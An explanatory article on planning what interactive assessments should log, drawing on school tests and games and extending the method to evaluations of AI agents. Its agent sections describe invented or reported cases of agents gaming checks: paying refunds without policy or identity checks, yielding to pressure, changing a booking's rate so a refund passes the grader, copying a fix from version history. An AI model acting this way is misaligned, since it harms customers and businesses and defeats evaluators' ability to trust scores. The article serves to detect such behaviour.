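# Designing logs and telemetry so that interactive assessments yield usable evidence

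## What interactive assessments record, and why it has to be decided in advance

An interactive assessment puts a person or an AI agent into a game, a simulation or working software and judges what they do there. For example, pupils experiment with a simulated air conditioner, adults work through a mock inbox, and AI agents repair code or answer customers. The software can record clicks, typed text and changed files, along with the time of each. Designers and programmers have to decide what to record before anyone takes the test, because events that the software doesn't store usually can't be recovered later.

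A customer asks a customer-service agent, a language model that can call software tools, for an $80 refund. Company policy allows refunds of up to $100 if the agent has first confirmed the customer's identity. The table shows two invented attempts at this task, which adapts an illustration in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

| Step | First attempt | Second attempt |
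|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the refund policy | Issues an $80 refund |
| 2 | Checks the customer's identity | Sends a confirmation |
| 3 | Issues an $80 refund | Marks the ticket resolved |
| 4 | Sends a confirmation | |
| 5 | Marks the ticket resolved | |

A grading program then checks the company's database. Both attempts pass, because the refund was processed and the ticket resolved each time. But the second agent paid without reading the policy or finding out who it was paying, and it would probably have paid a thief. A pass on a programming task also doesn't show how the agent succeeded. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent that fixes a bug may have understood it or may have copied the patch from the project's version history.

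Each entry in the table is an *event*, a record of one occurrence with at least a type, a time or place in the order, and an identifier of who or what it belongs to. The stored events and related records, such as the agent's instructions, make up the *log*. An agent's *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of its outputs, tool calls and tool results in one attempt. The grading program instead used an *environment state*, the contents of the system (files, database rows, settings) at a given moment.

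Analysts seldom want raw events. Checking an identity may take three tool calls, which the analyst groups into one *action*, a meaningful act at a point in time. Reading the policy page is a *process state*, a stretch of work with a start, an end and a duration. A *process indicator* is a variable computed from actions and process states, such as the number of checks made before paying. Such indicators now receive public attention. The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, reported among its 2025 results that "hasty reading", quick but inaccurate, had nearly doubled to 9% since 2018.

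The *claim* is what the assessor wants to conclude from all this, for instance that the agent follows the refund policy. A *validity argument* is the chain of reasons and evidence that supports such an interpretation of a score. OECD's *Defining the conceptual assessment framework for complex competencies* divides the underlying reasoning into the claim, the data, a warrant (the reason why these data count for this claim) and alternative explanations. One alternative explanation for the second attempt is that the agent's instructions may have already included the policy, so it didn't need to look it up. An analyst can check this only if the log includes the instructions. Even if it did not need to look up the policy, the missing identity check would still need explaining.

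### The three models of evidence-centered design

Robert Mislevy, Russell Almond and Linda Steinberg developed evidence-centered design (ECD), a method for reasoning from claims to records, in the late 1990s at Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. As Shute explains in *The Essence of ECD*, its premise is that nobody can observe an ability directly. We infer the ability from behavior, and the method requires designers to write that inference down. Mislevy and Riconscente, in *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, pair each of ECD's core models with a question: what are we measuring (the student model), how do we measure it (the evidence model), and where do we measure it (the task model)?

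The student model lists the abilities in the claim and the relations between them. In Shute's tennis example, the model has variables for strokes, serve and footwork. Footwork has the most weight because a good stroke depends on it, so a player with a strong serve, strong strokes and poor footwork is rated between low and medium overall. For the refund agent, the variables might be knowledge of the policy and care with customers' accounts.

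The task model describes situations that bring the behavior out. To assess tennis ability, a task would need to have people play on more than one kind of court, rather than write an essay about tennis. Shute notes that testing Rafael Nadal only on clay might overestimate his general ability, while testing him only on grass would underestimate it. The refund task described above has a similar weakness, because if every simulated customer is honest and within the limit, carelessness never hurts the agent's results.

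The evidence model connects the two and has two parts. The first is a set of *evidence rules*, which turn behavior into values. Shute scores a forehand on three indicators worth six points in total. A player who earns one point on each gets 3/6, or 0.50, which counts as "medium" under her cut-scores. The second part is a statistical model that combines such values across observations. Shute uses a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities for different skills, so a medium forehand also shifts the estimates for strokes and for tennis as a whole.

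Evidence rules determine what an assessment has to log. On a multiple-choice test, the rule compares the marked option with the key, so only the marked option has to be stored. A rule for an interactive task may need much more. In the OECD's example, opening a hint counts as productive help-seeking only if the student has already tried the problem and failed. If the software stores hint clicks but not failed attempts, the rule can't be applied. In a simulation or game, designers also need to know the situation in which the player acted. The OECD describes an assessment built into the game *Plants vs. Zombies*, where planting sunflowers early showed that a player understood that sun power was scarce. The researchers tracked the players' moves together with the changing state of the game.

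Designers do not have to foresee every use of a log, because analysts can add evidence rules after the test. In an assessment where people configured a computer network, experts wrote scoring rules in advance, and data mining then suggested other possible evidence of efficiency: the number of commands, the total time, and how often people switched between devices. But the mining relied on time-stamped entries that the software had already stored. Nobody can add an unrecorded event after the test, which is the main reason to work back from the claims to a list of events before testing starts.

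Even a complete record can be interpreted in more than one way. According to the OECD, a student who clicks on everything in a simulation may be exploring with confidence or may have stopped taking the task seriously. Designers who face this problem often have to change the task, either by adding a control that captures the behavior they want to measure or by limiting what the student can do.

### How process records became routine

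Large testing programs acquired process records mostly because they moved to computers for other reasons. PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, was the first major international program to do so, and its interview software logged most of what respondents did in 2012, with time stamps, according to *International PIAAC Log Files* from GESIS, a German social science institute. Some respondents took the assessment on paper, although GESIS calls the measurement fully computer-based. They lacked computer experience, failed a basic computer test or opted out, so the logs cover 87% of the Dutch sample and only 53% of the Estonian one.

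*Technology-Based Assessment* (Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo, 2025) describes the same move in PISA and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which monitors American pupils. PISA transferred reading, mathematics and science to computers in 2015. NAEP began with writing in 2011, added a technology and engineering test in 2014 and followed with mathematics and reading in 2017. The 2015 PISA tests consisted largely of computer versions of paper items, and NAEP's mathematics and reading tests still relied mainly on traditional questions, which explains much of the trouble that came later.

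Digital assessments now routinely collect process data as a by-product. The public files of the digital version of PIRLS 2021, an international reading study, include the time spent on each item and the number of visits to it, and *Demand-Sensitive Time Allocation in Digital Reading* uses records from 121,908 students in 25 education systems. Testers use such data in widely different ways, which Bergner and von Davier (2019), in *Process Data in NAEP*, place on a scale of five levels. Each higher level requires more from the log. At the lowest level, testers consider only outcomes and ignore the process; in the middle, process data supplement the outcome, first as an aid and then as an essential part; at the top, testers score the process itself.

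### The by-product problem

Early logs could not always provide the evidence needed. OECD's *What log files are and why they are useful* describes the PIAAC log files as traces of the communication between the respondent's screen and a server. Software developers decided what to transmit based on what the program needed to run. Data on scrolling and mouse movements stayed on the respondent's machine, so the logs don't include them.

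The program sent typed numbers to the server only when the respondent left the item. As a result, the recorded time between answering and moving on is zero for every item with a typed number, which is 31 of the 49 numeracy items. No later analysis can recover how long people paused, perhaps to check their work. The OECD has called log files "largely an unintended by-product" of testing by computer.

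Stephen Provasnik asked whether process data were "rich new soil or a quixotic quest" in a keynote at a conference on log files in Dublin in May 2019. He observed in his slides, which appear in the Educational Research Centre's *Opportunity versus Challenge*, that the items researchers were mining "were not written to support process data analysis".

He distinguishes log files, which contain everything the computer captured, from process data, which reflect the work of answering a question and exist only once somebody has decided which parts of the log are relevant. He compares this with a study of filmed school lessons in which researchers counted the words spoken by teachers and by pupils. They could have measured minutes instead, since the film didn't determine which measure to use. On this view, process data have no natural format, so a theory or a research question has to supply one.

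He likens the log to a spandrel, the roughly triangular space that appears where arches meet under a dome. Spandrels are a by-product of building the arches and the dome, and the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had borrowed the word for traits that evolution produced as side effects. Log files were likewise a by-product of delivering tests by computer, and had no intended use.

Two NAEP examples show the consequences. In a writing test, four pupils all scored six out of six, but plots of their typing differed greatly. One wrote steadily, another deleted and rewrote in several bursts, and a third typed nothing for almost half the time. In a mathematics item, analysts catalogued the order in which pupils dragged their answers into place, but the pupils also had scrap paper and calculators, so that order may have had little to do with the order of their thinking. Provasnik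 concludes that this context undermines any inference from the sequences.

He is more confident about using logs to check the test. NAEP staff once investigated an item that large numbers of pupils seemed to have skipped, found that the system had failed to save their answers, and recovered the answers from the log. Logs produced as a by-product suit this use because they record what the software did. Questions about pupils' thinking are harder to answer because process data are at best a proxy for it.

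His remedy has to begin before the test is written. The test's framework should set out the mental processes involved, item writers should specify which of them each item is meant to capture, and programmers should deliberately write code to record them. The process data should be defined at the start, not found by searching the log afterwards. He concedes that this is a lot to ask. Item writers are experts in their subject but seldom in cognition, nobody yet knows well enough which processes matter, and a pupil who solves the problem in her head leaves nothing to record. He also doubts that it is fair to mark people down for behaviour, such as slowness, when nobody told them it would count. He presents the address as an initial exploration and leaves his own question open.

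By-product logs have had successes too. In a 2012 PISA item, pupils had to work out how an air conditioner's controls affected the climate in a room. According to the OECD's account of Greiff, Wüstenberg and Avvisati (2015), the logs showed which pupils varied one control at a time, regardless of whether they answered correctly. The difference from the mathematics item seems to be that pupils can find out what a control does only by moving it, which the software can record, whereas it can't record a calculation on scrap paper.

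The PISA 2025 Learning in the Digital World assessment is the largest attempt so far to follow the advice. Its designers used evidence-centered design from the outset, and *Evaluating Students' Scientific Inquiry Strategies in Large-Scale Digital Assessments*, by Srivastava, Linsenmayer and colleagues, describes open-ended tasks that let analysts assess how systematically students experiment. It is too early to say how well this worked. Scores for computational problem solving came out in September 2026, but the OECD will analyse self-regulated learning separately, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. That component probably depends most on interpreting behavior, and the OECD plans to publish the full results in May 2027 (OECD, 2026).

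### The parts of an AI agent evaluation

An evaluation of an AI agent has more parts than a school test, and any of them can affect the score. The *task* is the problem, with its instructions and criteria for success. The *model* is the language model under test. The *scaffold* consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that make the model an agent. The *environment* consists of the files, databases or web pages the agent can read and change. The *harness* runs the agent on the tasks, hosts the environment, records the run and passes the result to the *grader*, the program, model or person that produces the score.

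*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in enough detail to fill in every part.

| Part | Refund example | Cybersecurity evaluation by Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Handle an $80 refund request | 40 challenges to find a hidden string of text, ten runs of each |
| Model | A language model | Models with reasoning switched on and up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt |
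| Scaffold | Prompt and customer-service tools | A loop of reasoning and acting, a system prompt, tools for running Bash and Python code |
| Environment | Customer database and tickets | An isolated Linux system |
| Harness | Software that runs and records the attempts | Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework |
| Grader | Check of the final database | Pass or fail on the submitted string, with unlimited submissions |

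The terms are not settled. Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and the software that runs the tests an "evaluation harness", so "the harness" alone can mean either. The components also overlap in practice. Kirgis and colleagues note that benchmarks, the published sets of tasks, often ship with their own scaffolding. A score always reflects the model and the scaffold together, so a log that names only the model leaves out part of what the evaluator tested.

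Anthropic also separates the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Graders can also fail an agent that did well. Recording only a "fail" would have hidden that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution.

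An agent's trajectory is richer than the PIAAC files, since it often includes the model's written reasoning, but it originates in much the same way. For models that Anthropic serves, the trajectory is the list of messages that passed between the model and the software calling it, and the agent could not have run without those messages. If another program changed a database row between two tool calls, the list doesn't show the change unless the agent happened to look at that row.

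## Working back from the claim to the list of events

Designers can derive most of a log from the claim they hope to make. The worksheet below has six entries, each building on the ones above it. The right-hand column applies it to Save Patch, a fractions game in which pupils lay pieces of rope along a path so that a character travels exactly the right distance.

| Entry | Question | Save Patch |
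|---|---|---|
| Claim | What do we want to say about the test-taker? | The pupil understands that a denominator is the number of equal parts in one whole |
| Behavior | What would someone do if the claim were true? | Cut the rope into pieces that match the marks on the path |
| Evidence rule | How do we turn that behavior into a value? | The pieces at each sign add up to the distance to the next sign: yes or no. If no, note the denominator |
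| Events and fields | What does the rule need as input? | Each piece laid: pupil, level, sign, size of the piece, new total |
| Rival explanation | What else could produce the same value? | The pupil laid the ropes in the order in which the game offered them |
| Extra fields | What would expose the rival? | The ropes on offer and their order, the sequence of the pupil's moves, restarts |

The first four entries follow evidence-centered design. The last two add the alternative explanations from the validity argument. If a log holds only the inputs to the rule, an analyst can compute a score but cannot tell when it is misleading. *Into the Black Box* (Kerr, 2014) found evidence of the rival explanation in the table. Some pupils avoided the mathematics by placing every rope in the order offered, which would work on any level that order suited.

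Once the rule is written precisely, the fourth entry follows almost automatically. *Identifying Observable Outcomes in Game-Based Assessments* (Almond, Shute and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Physics Playground, a game in which players steer a ball to a balloon. The example rule counts how often a player changes the air resistance. It adds one if the player moved a slider, the level is of the type that has sliders, the slider controls air resistance, and its new value differs from its old value. The programmers therefore have to store the level, the control and both values. Without the old value, the rule would also count a player who picked up the slider and put it back in the same place.

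Filling in the worksheet can also show that the task has to change. The Physics Playground team kept a spreadsheet of competencies with a column for evidence, but the game could not supply any evidence for momentum. A player who understands momentum should be able to adjust the ball's mass effectively, but the first version of the game gave every ball the same mass. Better logging would not have helped, so the team built new levels in which players can adjust the mass, along with gravity, air resistance and bounciness.

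### How the Save Patch team designed its log

CRESST, an assessment research center at the University of California, Los Angeles, built Save Patch with a games laboratory at the University of Southern California. The team started from a list of what pupils should understand, which it called *knowledge specifications*. The list has thirteen statements under four headings: the whole unit, addition, the denominator and the numerator. One statement is that a denominator gives the number of identical parts in a whole unit.

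These statements shaped the game as well as the log. The path is a number line, with gray posts at the whole units and red posts at the parts between them. The game does not let pupils combine ropes with different denominators, so a pupil who wants to add 1/2 and 1/3 must first convert them to 3/6 and 2/6. When the pupil presses "Go", the character walks the distance laid out at each sign in turn.

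Chung and Kerr (2012), in *A Primer on Data Logging to Support Extraction of Meaningful Information*, make six recommendations, with Save Patch as their example:

1. Decide which behavior to log ahead of time.
2. Record the behavior itself, and leave inferences about it for later.
3. Log behavior that corresponds directly to the knowledge, skills and attitudes under study.
4. Store enough information to make each entry unambiguous at the chosen level of detail.
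5. Store the context, so that an analyst can connect the entry to one player's experience of the game.
6. Use a structured format with separators between the fields.

Kerr illustrates the resulting log with nine rows for a hypothetical pupil who adds 2/3 to the first sign.

| Game time | Code | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3044.927 | 2050 | Cuts a rope | From 1/1 to 3/3 |
| 3051.117 | 3000 | Selects a piece | 1/3 |
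| 3054.667 | 3010 | Adds it to a sign | Sign 1/0, adds 1/3, total 1/3 |
| 3058.443 | 3000 | Selects a piece | 1/3 |
| 3064.924 | 3010 | Adds it to a sign | Sign 1/0, adds 1/3, total 2/3 |
| 3088.886 | 3020 | Presses "Go" | Stage 2, level 3 |
| 3097.562 | 3021 | Character moves | Right from 1/0, length 2/3 |
| 3106.224 | 4020 | Receives feedback | Success, "Congratulations!" |
| 3108.491 | 5000 | Advances | Stage 2, level 4 |

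Each row also holds the pupil's number and, according to Kerr, the level, which the table omits. The label "1/0" is the sign's position on the grid, not a fraction.

The first digit of the code gives the family of the event. The 1000s hold general information such as the game version, the 2000s the basic handling of objects, and the 3000s mathematical decisions. The 4000s cover success and failure, the 5000s movement between levels and menus, and the 6000s the help system. To find out how often a pupil restarted a level, an analyst counts the rows with code 4010 and doesn't have to work out afterwards which clicks were restarts. If a family of events turns out to be useless, the analyst can ignore its rows without removing them from the file.

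An analyst can understand each row without the others. The fifth row gives the sign, the piece and the new total, so the analyst can see that the sign now holds 2/3 without adding up earlier rows. The log has no column for judgments such as "understands thirds". It includes the word "success" only because the game displayed that message to the pupil.

The programmers didn't log clicks that did nothing, such as clicks on the background. Kerr explains that these would add variation unrelated to fractions. Volume is another reason to be selective. *Identifying Key Features of Student Performance in Educational Video Games and Simulations* (Kerr and Chung, 2012) reports that about 135 people playing a simple puzzle game for half an hour can generate over 400,000 rows.

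But an action can matter even if it leaves the game unchanged. If a pupil tries to add 1/4 to a sign that holds 1/3, the game blocks the attempt and the sign stays at 1/3. Kerr's example data include such attempts and record both fractions. One of the errors she identified depends on them. Some pupils read the distance 4/3 as 1 1/3, laid down a whole rope and then tried to add a third to it, which the game doesn't allow. If the Save Patch programmers had stored only changes to the game, they would have lost this error. They also stored deliberate actions, which seems the better criterion.

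**Each row needs to record context.** Adding a 1/2 rope to the first sign can be correct in a level marked in halves but is a mistake in a level marked in thirds. Kerr therefore separated the data by level before looking for patterns. Almond and colleagues make the same point with a flight simulator, where lowering the landing gear is necessary during landing but probably a bad idea in a thunderstorm.

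Some messages in the Physics Playground log did not include the level, so the scoring software had to infer it from the most recent "level started" message. This works as long as every such message arrives in the right order. If one went missing, the software would probably score the player's next moves by the rules of the previous level. Including the level in every message takes more space but removes this risk.

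### The worksheet for an AI agent: an invented example

The same worksheet works for an AI agent. In this invented example, a travel company uses a customer-service agent to handle hotel refunds. A booking is eligible if the customer paid the flexible rate and cancels at least 48 hours before check-in. A second language model plays the customer, with instructions to ask for a refund and to press again after each refusal, up to three times. It may claim to be ill or say that another employee has already promised the refund.

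Half the attempts involve an eligible booking, because otherwise an agent that refused everybody would get a perfect score. In some attempts the customer accepts the first answer. If the agent still makes wrong payments in those attempts, pressure from the customer can't be the whole explanation.

| Entry | Refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent refunds eligible bookings and no others, even when the customer presses it |
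| Behavior | It checks the booking against the policy, pays if the booking is eligible, and otherwise keeps refusing or hands the case to a person |
| Evidence rule | Ineligible booking: pass if the agent never requests a refund. Eligible booking: pass if the agent obtains one refund of the right amount. Attempts meant to test pressure count only if the customer pressed at least twice or the agent had already requested a refund |
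| Events and fields | Each refund request: attempt, place in the order, booking, amount, result. Each customer message: place in the order, text. The booking's rate, check-in time and cancellation time |
| Rival explanations | The agent never received the policy. The refund tool failed. The simulated customer gave up early or changed its story |
| Extra fields | The instructions and policy text that the agent received, the error message from any failed tool call, the customer's instructions |

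A customer might ask for $240 back for a booking that isn't eligible for a refund. The agent refuses at first. After the customer's second push, it calls the refund tool, the payment service times out, and the agent tells the customer that it can't help. The company's database contains no refund, so a grader that looks only at the database would pass an agent that gave in. To detect this, the log must store the agent's refund call separately from its result. As with the refused ropes in Save Patch, the attempt is the evidence, and the system's final state doesn't include it.

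The simulated customer can also make an attempt unusable as evidence about pressure. If the customer thanks the agent after the first refusal, the attempt doesn't test how the agent handles pressure, so the rule excludes it from the pressure score. An analyst can apply this part of the rule only if the log includes the customer's messages, because an easy customer and a persistent one would look the same in a record of the agent's tool calls alone.

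Under Chung and Kerr's second recommendation, the software should not write "agent gave in: yes or no" straight into the log. Suppose the agent refuses the refund but offers a $240 voucher. The company may decide only after the test whether that counts as giving in, and an analyst who has the text of the offer can apply either definition.

Sometimes the software has to make an inference during the test. Physics Playground, for example, has to classify a drawn shape as a ramp, a lever or a springboard. This requires details of the object's position and motion that only the game has, so the team put the recognition code in the game and logged its classifications. It also helps to store the drawing, because nobody can correct a wrong classification later without it.

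### When test-takers do something unforeseen

A worksheet covers only the behavior its writers thought of. This is a serious objection because players rarely interact with a game exactly as its designers envision, as Owen and Baker point out in *Learning Analytics for Games*. The designers of Save Patch expected pupils to misjudge the size of the whole unit or the number of pieces to lay, but not to have trouble reading the denominator. On a path marked in thirds, some pupils counted only the two posts inside the unit and cut their ropes into halves, while others also counted the posts at the ends and used fourths. Some pupils also laid every rope correctly and then restarted the level without pressing "Go".

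Kerr found these patterns with cluster analysis, a statistical method she used to group actions that tended to occur in the same attempts. She writes that without it, the team could have interpreted less than half of what pupils did in the game. As in the computer-network assessment, the team could add these patterns afterwards, because the programmers had stored the size of every piece. If they had stored only "wrong piece", the team could not have told the pupils who used halves from those who used fourths.

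Kerr and Chung separate two uses of the same log. Analysts can calculate evidence they specified in advance, such as the last level a pupil reached, or they can explore the log for evidence that nobody specified. A pattern found by exploration can then become a planned rule. For her dissertation, Kerr took the strategies that she and Chung had identified in the earlier study, applied them to new pupils, and labelled whatever did not fit as "unknown error". When she grouped the pupils by how their strategies changed from one attempt to the next, the groups differed in their scores on paper tests before and after the game, but not in how much they had improved. The patterns seem to reflect what pupils knew about fractions, but they did not show who was learning more.

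#### Logging more than the plan requires

One reply to the objection is to log much more than the planned core. Owen and Baker, in *Fueling Prediction of Player Decisions*, recommend recording the player's actions, the game's feedback to the player, and the start and end of each stage. They include the context of every event, and its result if it has one. They favor planning measures during game design, but don't want the plan to limit what the game records. They consider a thorough log especially important once a game is on the market, when developers can't easily change the logging.

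Owen and Baker tested the value of detail with Progenitor X, a game in which players grow healthy cells to cure a zombie infection. Researchers read through records of play and counted how often each player engaged in thoughtful exploration. Owen and Baker then built two models to predict that count. The first used more than eighty features, which are variables that analysts construct from the log, such as failures per objective or the types of cell collected. The second, which they call the "raw data" model, used 21 variables, all times or counts of completed stages. For players left out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.627 for the first model and 0.28 for the second. The first model thus explained about 39% of the variation between players and the second about 8%.

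Owen and Baker credit the difference to feature engineering, the construction of such variables. But the second model also had no data on successes, failures, tool use or cell types, so the comparison mixes the effect of better variables with that of a more detailed record. The researchers also added features about the final level after early analyses had shown that it predicted exploration, which may have made the first model look somewhat better than it was. This mixing of effects matters less to someone designing a log, because a game that stored only times and completions would have recorded little more than the weaker model used.

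The second test is less encouraging. In *Game-Based Learning Prediction Model Construction* (2025), Lu, Griffin and colleagues studied Mission HydroSci, a game in which middle-school pupils manage water on a newly discovered planet. The team built the logging system together with the game. To choose which events to log, they divided play into gaming, learning and instructional activities, then logged movement, object handling, quests, dialogue, scientific arguments and tool use. When choosing groups of features, the team drew on an earlier paper from the project, *Serious Game Analytics by Design* (2023), which reported a field test of the system.

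In 2019, for the second field test, 806 pupils played the game. The researchers removed incomplete records, which left 354 pupils, and constructed 57 features for each. They trained five kinds of statistical model to predict which pupils would score a total of at least 2 on three questions about water flow asked after the game, and tested the models on a fifth of the pupils. The table gives the range across the five models.

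| Features used | Number | Pupils classified correctly | Low performers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores earned inside the game | 10 | 61–76% | 0–40% |
| Behavior in the game | 45 | 63–73% | 10–30% |
| All features | 57 | 81–86% | 40–75% |

Of the 354 pupils, 251 were high performers, so a model that labeled every pupil a high performer would be right about 71% of the time. One of the five models did this when given only the in-game scores. With behavior alone, the best model reached only 73% and missed most of the low performers, the pupils a teacher would most want to find.

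The jump to over 80% comes with the full set of features, and Lu and colleagues conclude that combining progress in the game with behavior gives the best predictions. But the full set also includes the teacher's identity and the pupil's score on a test taken before the game, and a low score on that test was among the strongest predictors. Lu and colleagues do not report a model that uses the earlier test alone, or one that combines progress and behavior without it. The study therefore doesn't show how much the log contributed, and their conclusion that the results validate the approach seems too strong. They also appear to have selected the features using all 354 pupils before setting the test group aside, which tends to inflate measured accuracy.

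They had expected the scores for scientific argument to matter, but these were unrelated to the outcome, possibly because they counted only right and wrong submissions and ignored how pupils ordered their steps and used the help tools. They had no features for off-task behavior and suspect that this is why the models missed so many low performers. They had also removed pupils with more than 30% of their data missing, many of whom may have been low performers who gave up early.

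A broad log also creates more chances to be misled. In Mission HydroSci, pupils for whom jumping made up a larger share of events did slightly worse on the questions about water. A worksheet about water flow would not have included jumping, which may be a sign of distraction. But with more than fifty features, a few will seem to matter by chance, and the interval around the estimate for jumping only just excluded zero. Before anyone scores pupils on a pattern like this, they need to consider a rival explanation and check the pattern on new players.

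#### Storing broadly, scoring narrowly, and revising

Logging many kinds of events makes scoring slower. In a 2019 field trial of Physics Playground, about 200 pupils played for some five hours each and produced over 4.5 million log entries. The software had to score them almost immediately because the game used some pupils' results to choose their next level. It fell far behind, mostly because it was examining events that no rule applied to. After the first day, the team cut the number of values the software calculated from 14 to four and the number of rules from 23 to nine. The team could then filter out irrelevant events before scoring, which reduced the number of events to score by a factor of about 500.

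The filter sat between the stored log and the scoring software, so dropping a rule did not remove data from the log. This suggests that designers can settle much of the dispute between planned and exploratory logging by using the worksheet to decide which events the software must score during the test, and storing a wider set for later analysis. How wide that set should be also depends on privacy, which is a greater concern with children than with simulated customers.

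The refund agent shows why it helps to log a wider set of events. Suppose the agent has a tool for changing bookings and, under pressure, uses it to switch the customer from the fixed rate to the flexible rate before paying the refund. If the evidence rule checks the rate at the time of payment, the booking is eligible and the agent passes. A log of refund requests alone would not show the switch. If the log includes every tool call, an analyst can find the switch by reading a few attempts, and the designer can then base the rule on the original booking.

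A pilot is meant to produce such discoveries. Lu and colleagues advise collecting detailed data early in a project and trying out new logging on small groups of pupils before wider use. In their experience, even experts need several rounds to find out which events to log. A pilot can use the worksheet to check whether an analyst can fill in every value, and rule out every rival, from the log alone.

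Revising a log can change what its entries mean. In Kerr and Chung's 2012 account of Save Patch, selecting a piece has the code 2051, which belongs to the basic handling of objects. In Kerr's 2014 account, it has the code 3000 and counts as a mathematical decision. An analyst who pooled the two datasets and counted the 3000s would find more mathematical decisions in the later game even if pupils played identically. The version number, recorded among the codes in the 1000s, lets the analyst notice the change if someone has also kept the list of codes for each version.

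Evaluators of AI agents can revise their logging more freely than school testers can. They can add a missing field and run the agent again, whereas a pupil's second attempt is affected by having already seen the test. But a language model usually responds somewhat differently on each run, so a second run may not show why the agent paid out in one particular attempt. Answering that still depends on what the first log stored.

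## Choosing the level of detail and measuring time

After listing the events to log, designers still have to decide how detailed each record should be and how precisely the software should time it. "Reads the refund policy" could be one row in the log, or it could be separate rows for a page request, a dozen scroll movements and a click on the back button. The single row is easier to score, but the separate rows let an analyst see that someone scrolled past the paragraph on identity checks in half a second.

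### From clicks to indicators

The documentation of CBA ItemBuilder, a program for building computer-based tests, groups events by how much they depend on the task. The table adapts this scheme, from the chapter *Log and Process Data*, into ordered levels. The examples come from Job Search, a PIAAC item in which respondents look through a simulated page of search results and bookmark the job sites that require neither a fee nor registration.

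| Level | What it holds | Example from Job Search |
|---|---|---|
| Raw event | What happened to a button, key or mouse | Click on the third link |
| Event with task meaning | What that click meant in this item | Opens the site Great Jobs |
| Action or process state | An act, or a stretch of work | Opening Great Jobs (action), reading it (process state) |
| Process indicator | One summary value per person | Total time on relevant pages |

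Two test delivery programs can present an identical item and log different raw events, so *Log and Process Data* advises against computing indicators straight from raw events. Someone who knows the item has to add that the third link leads to Great Jobs to get from the first row to the second. An event with task meaning is often already an action, but a process state needs at least two events to mark its start and end.

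Analysts can combine detailed records into summaries after the test, but they can't recover the detail from the summaries. *Process Data*, a teaching module by Zhang, He and Kwon, compares two pupils working on a question. One opens the question, leaves it, then comes back and answers. The other answers, leaves and comes back. Both opened the question twice, left it twice and answered once, so their records would be identical in a file that stored only these counts. The order of events shows that the first pupil previewed the question and the second reviewed an answer.

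Totals hide differences in the same way. A minute on relevant pages may be one careful visit or twelve visits of five seconds. If the designers later decide that one of the pages wasn't relevant, an analyst can subtract the time spent on it if the log records each visit, but not if it records only the total.

Typed text raises a similar problem. If a program records it only when the respondent moves on, as PIAAC's did with typed numbers, analysts can't tell what respondents had written after two minutes, which they would need to know to estimate scores under a shorter time limit.

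Storing only raw events is also risky, because an analyst who no longer has the page can't interpret "Click on the third link." Storing each raw event together with its meaning in the task is safer. *Log and Process Data* recommends that item authors define this meaning in advance if deriving it later would be laborious.

The right level of detail depends on the evidence rule. In PISA's air-conditioner item, the log records the positions of the three controls each time a pupil pressed "Apply". The entry "1_0_0", for example, means that the pupil had raised the top control and left the other two in the middle. These entries are enough to tell whether a pupil varied one control at a time, but not to support a claim about hesitation, because they don't record when a pupil moved a control and put it back before pressing "Apply".

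Very fine detail has been useful in assessing writing. In a review for the OECD, Ercikan, Guo and Por describe research that used the pauses between keystrokes and the time pupils took within each word. These measures reflected fluency and improved predictions of how well pupils wrote. A program that saved the essay only once a minute would not have recorded these timings.

### Finite state machines

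Ulf Kroehne and Frank Goldhammer proposed a general method for getting from events to process states in 2018. They use a finite state machine, a set of rules for reading a log one event at a time. The machine is always in exactly one state, and each new event either leaves it there or moves it to another. A simplified machine for Job Search might have these rules:

| Current state | Next event | New state |
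|---|---|---|
| Reading the search results | Opens Great Jobs | Reading a relevant page |
| Reading a relevant page | Opens a page with nothing about fees or registration | Reading an irrelevant page |
| Reading a relevant page | Presses the home button | Reading the search results |
| Reading an irrelevant page | Presses the home button | Reading the search results |
| Reading the search results | Presses "Next" | Finished |

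The analyst specifies the machine's set of states *S*, set of event types *Σ*, transition function *δ*, starting state and one or more final states. If the machine is in state *q* and event *x* occurs, the new state is *q′ = δ(q, x)*. The function takes the current state as an input because the same event can mean different things in different states. In the table, the home button ends a relevant visit in one row and an irrelevant visit in another.

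One respondent's log has an entry at 164,959 milliseconds, when they opened Great Jobs from the search results, and the next at 166,984, when they pressed the home button. The first entry moves the machine into "reading a relevant page" and the second moves it back to the search results, so together they record one visit to a relevant page lasting 2,025 milliseconds. Adding up the durations of all such visits gives the total time on relevant pages.

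Ercikan and colleagues cite this indicator, from a 2021 paper by Goldhammer and others, as a measure of how people allocate their attention. But calling the time "reading" assumes that the respondent was reading. Two seconds is very little time to look for both a fee and a registration requirement, and time spent staring at the page while thinking about something else also counts toward the total. The interpretation therefore needs to be validated.

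The method also depends on how the item presents its information. Respondents have to click to see each job site, which gives every visit a start and an end. If the item had shown all the information in short extracts on the results page, the researchers would have needed something like eye-tracking to separate the time spent on each one.

Analysts can write a state machine after the test and run several over the same log. They can also compare tests delivered by different programs, because the states keep their definitions and only the event types change. Both uses require one kind of completeness in the log, which is that every transition leaves an event.

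#### Separating response times on a crowded screen

Kroehne and Goldhammer tried the method on the questionnaire that accompanied PISA in 2015. On one screen, students in Switzerland saw twelve questions about how often they used digital devices for various activities outside school. The platform logged when the screen appeared and each time a student selected an answer, but it could not log when a student began to read a question.

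The time between one answer and the next can serve as the time spent on a question, but the time before the first answer also includes reading the introduction to all twelve questions. This inflates the time for question 1 for most students, and the time for question 2 for a student who skips question 1. Kroehne and Goldhammer therefore gave each question two states. The machine uses one state for the first question a student answers, where the time includes the introduction, and the other for any question answered after that.

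The machine also has to assign each stretch of time to a question, which it does by looking ahead to the student's next answer. This is possible only once the log is finished. *Log and Process Data* points out that while a student is still working, nobody can tell whether the current answer is final. A game that scores players during play, such as Physics Playground, therefore could not use states that depend on later events.

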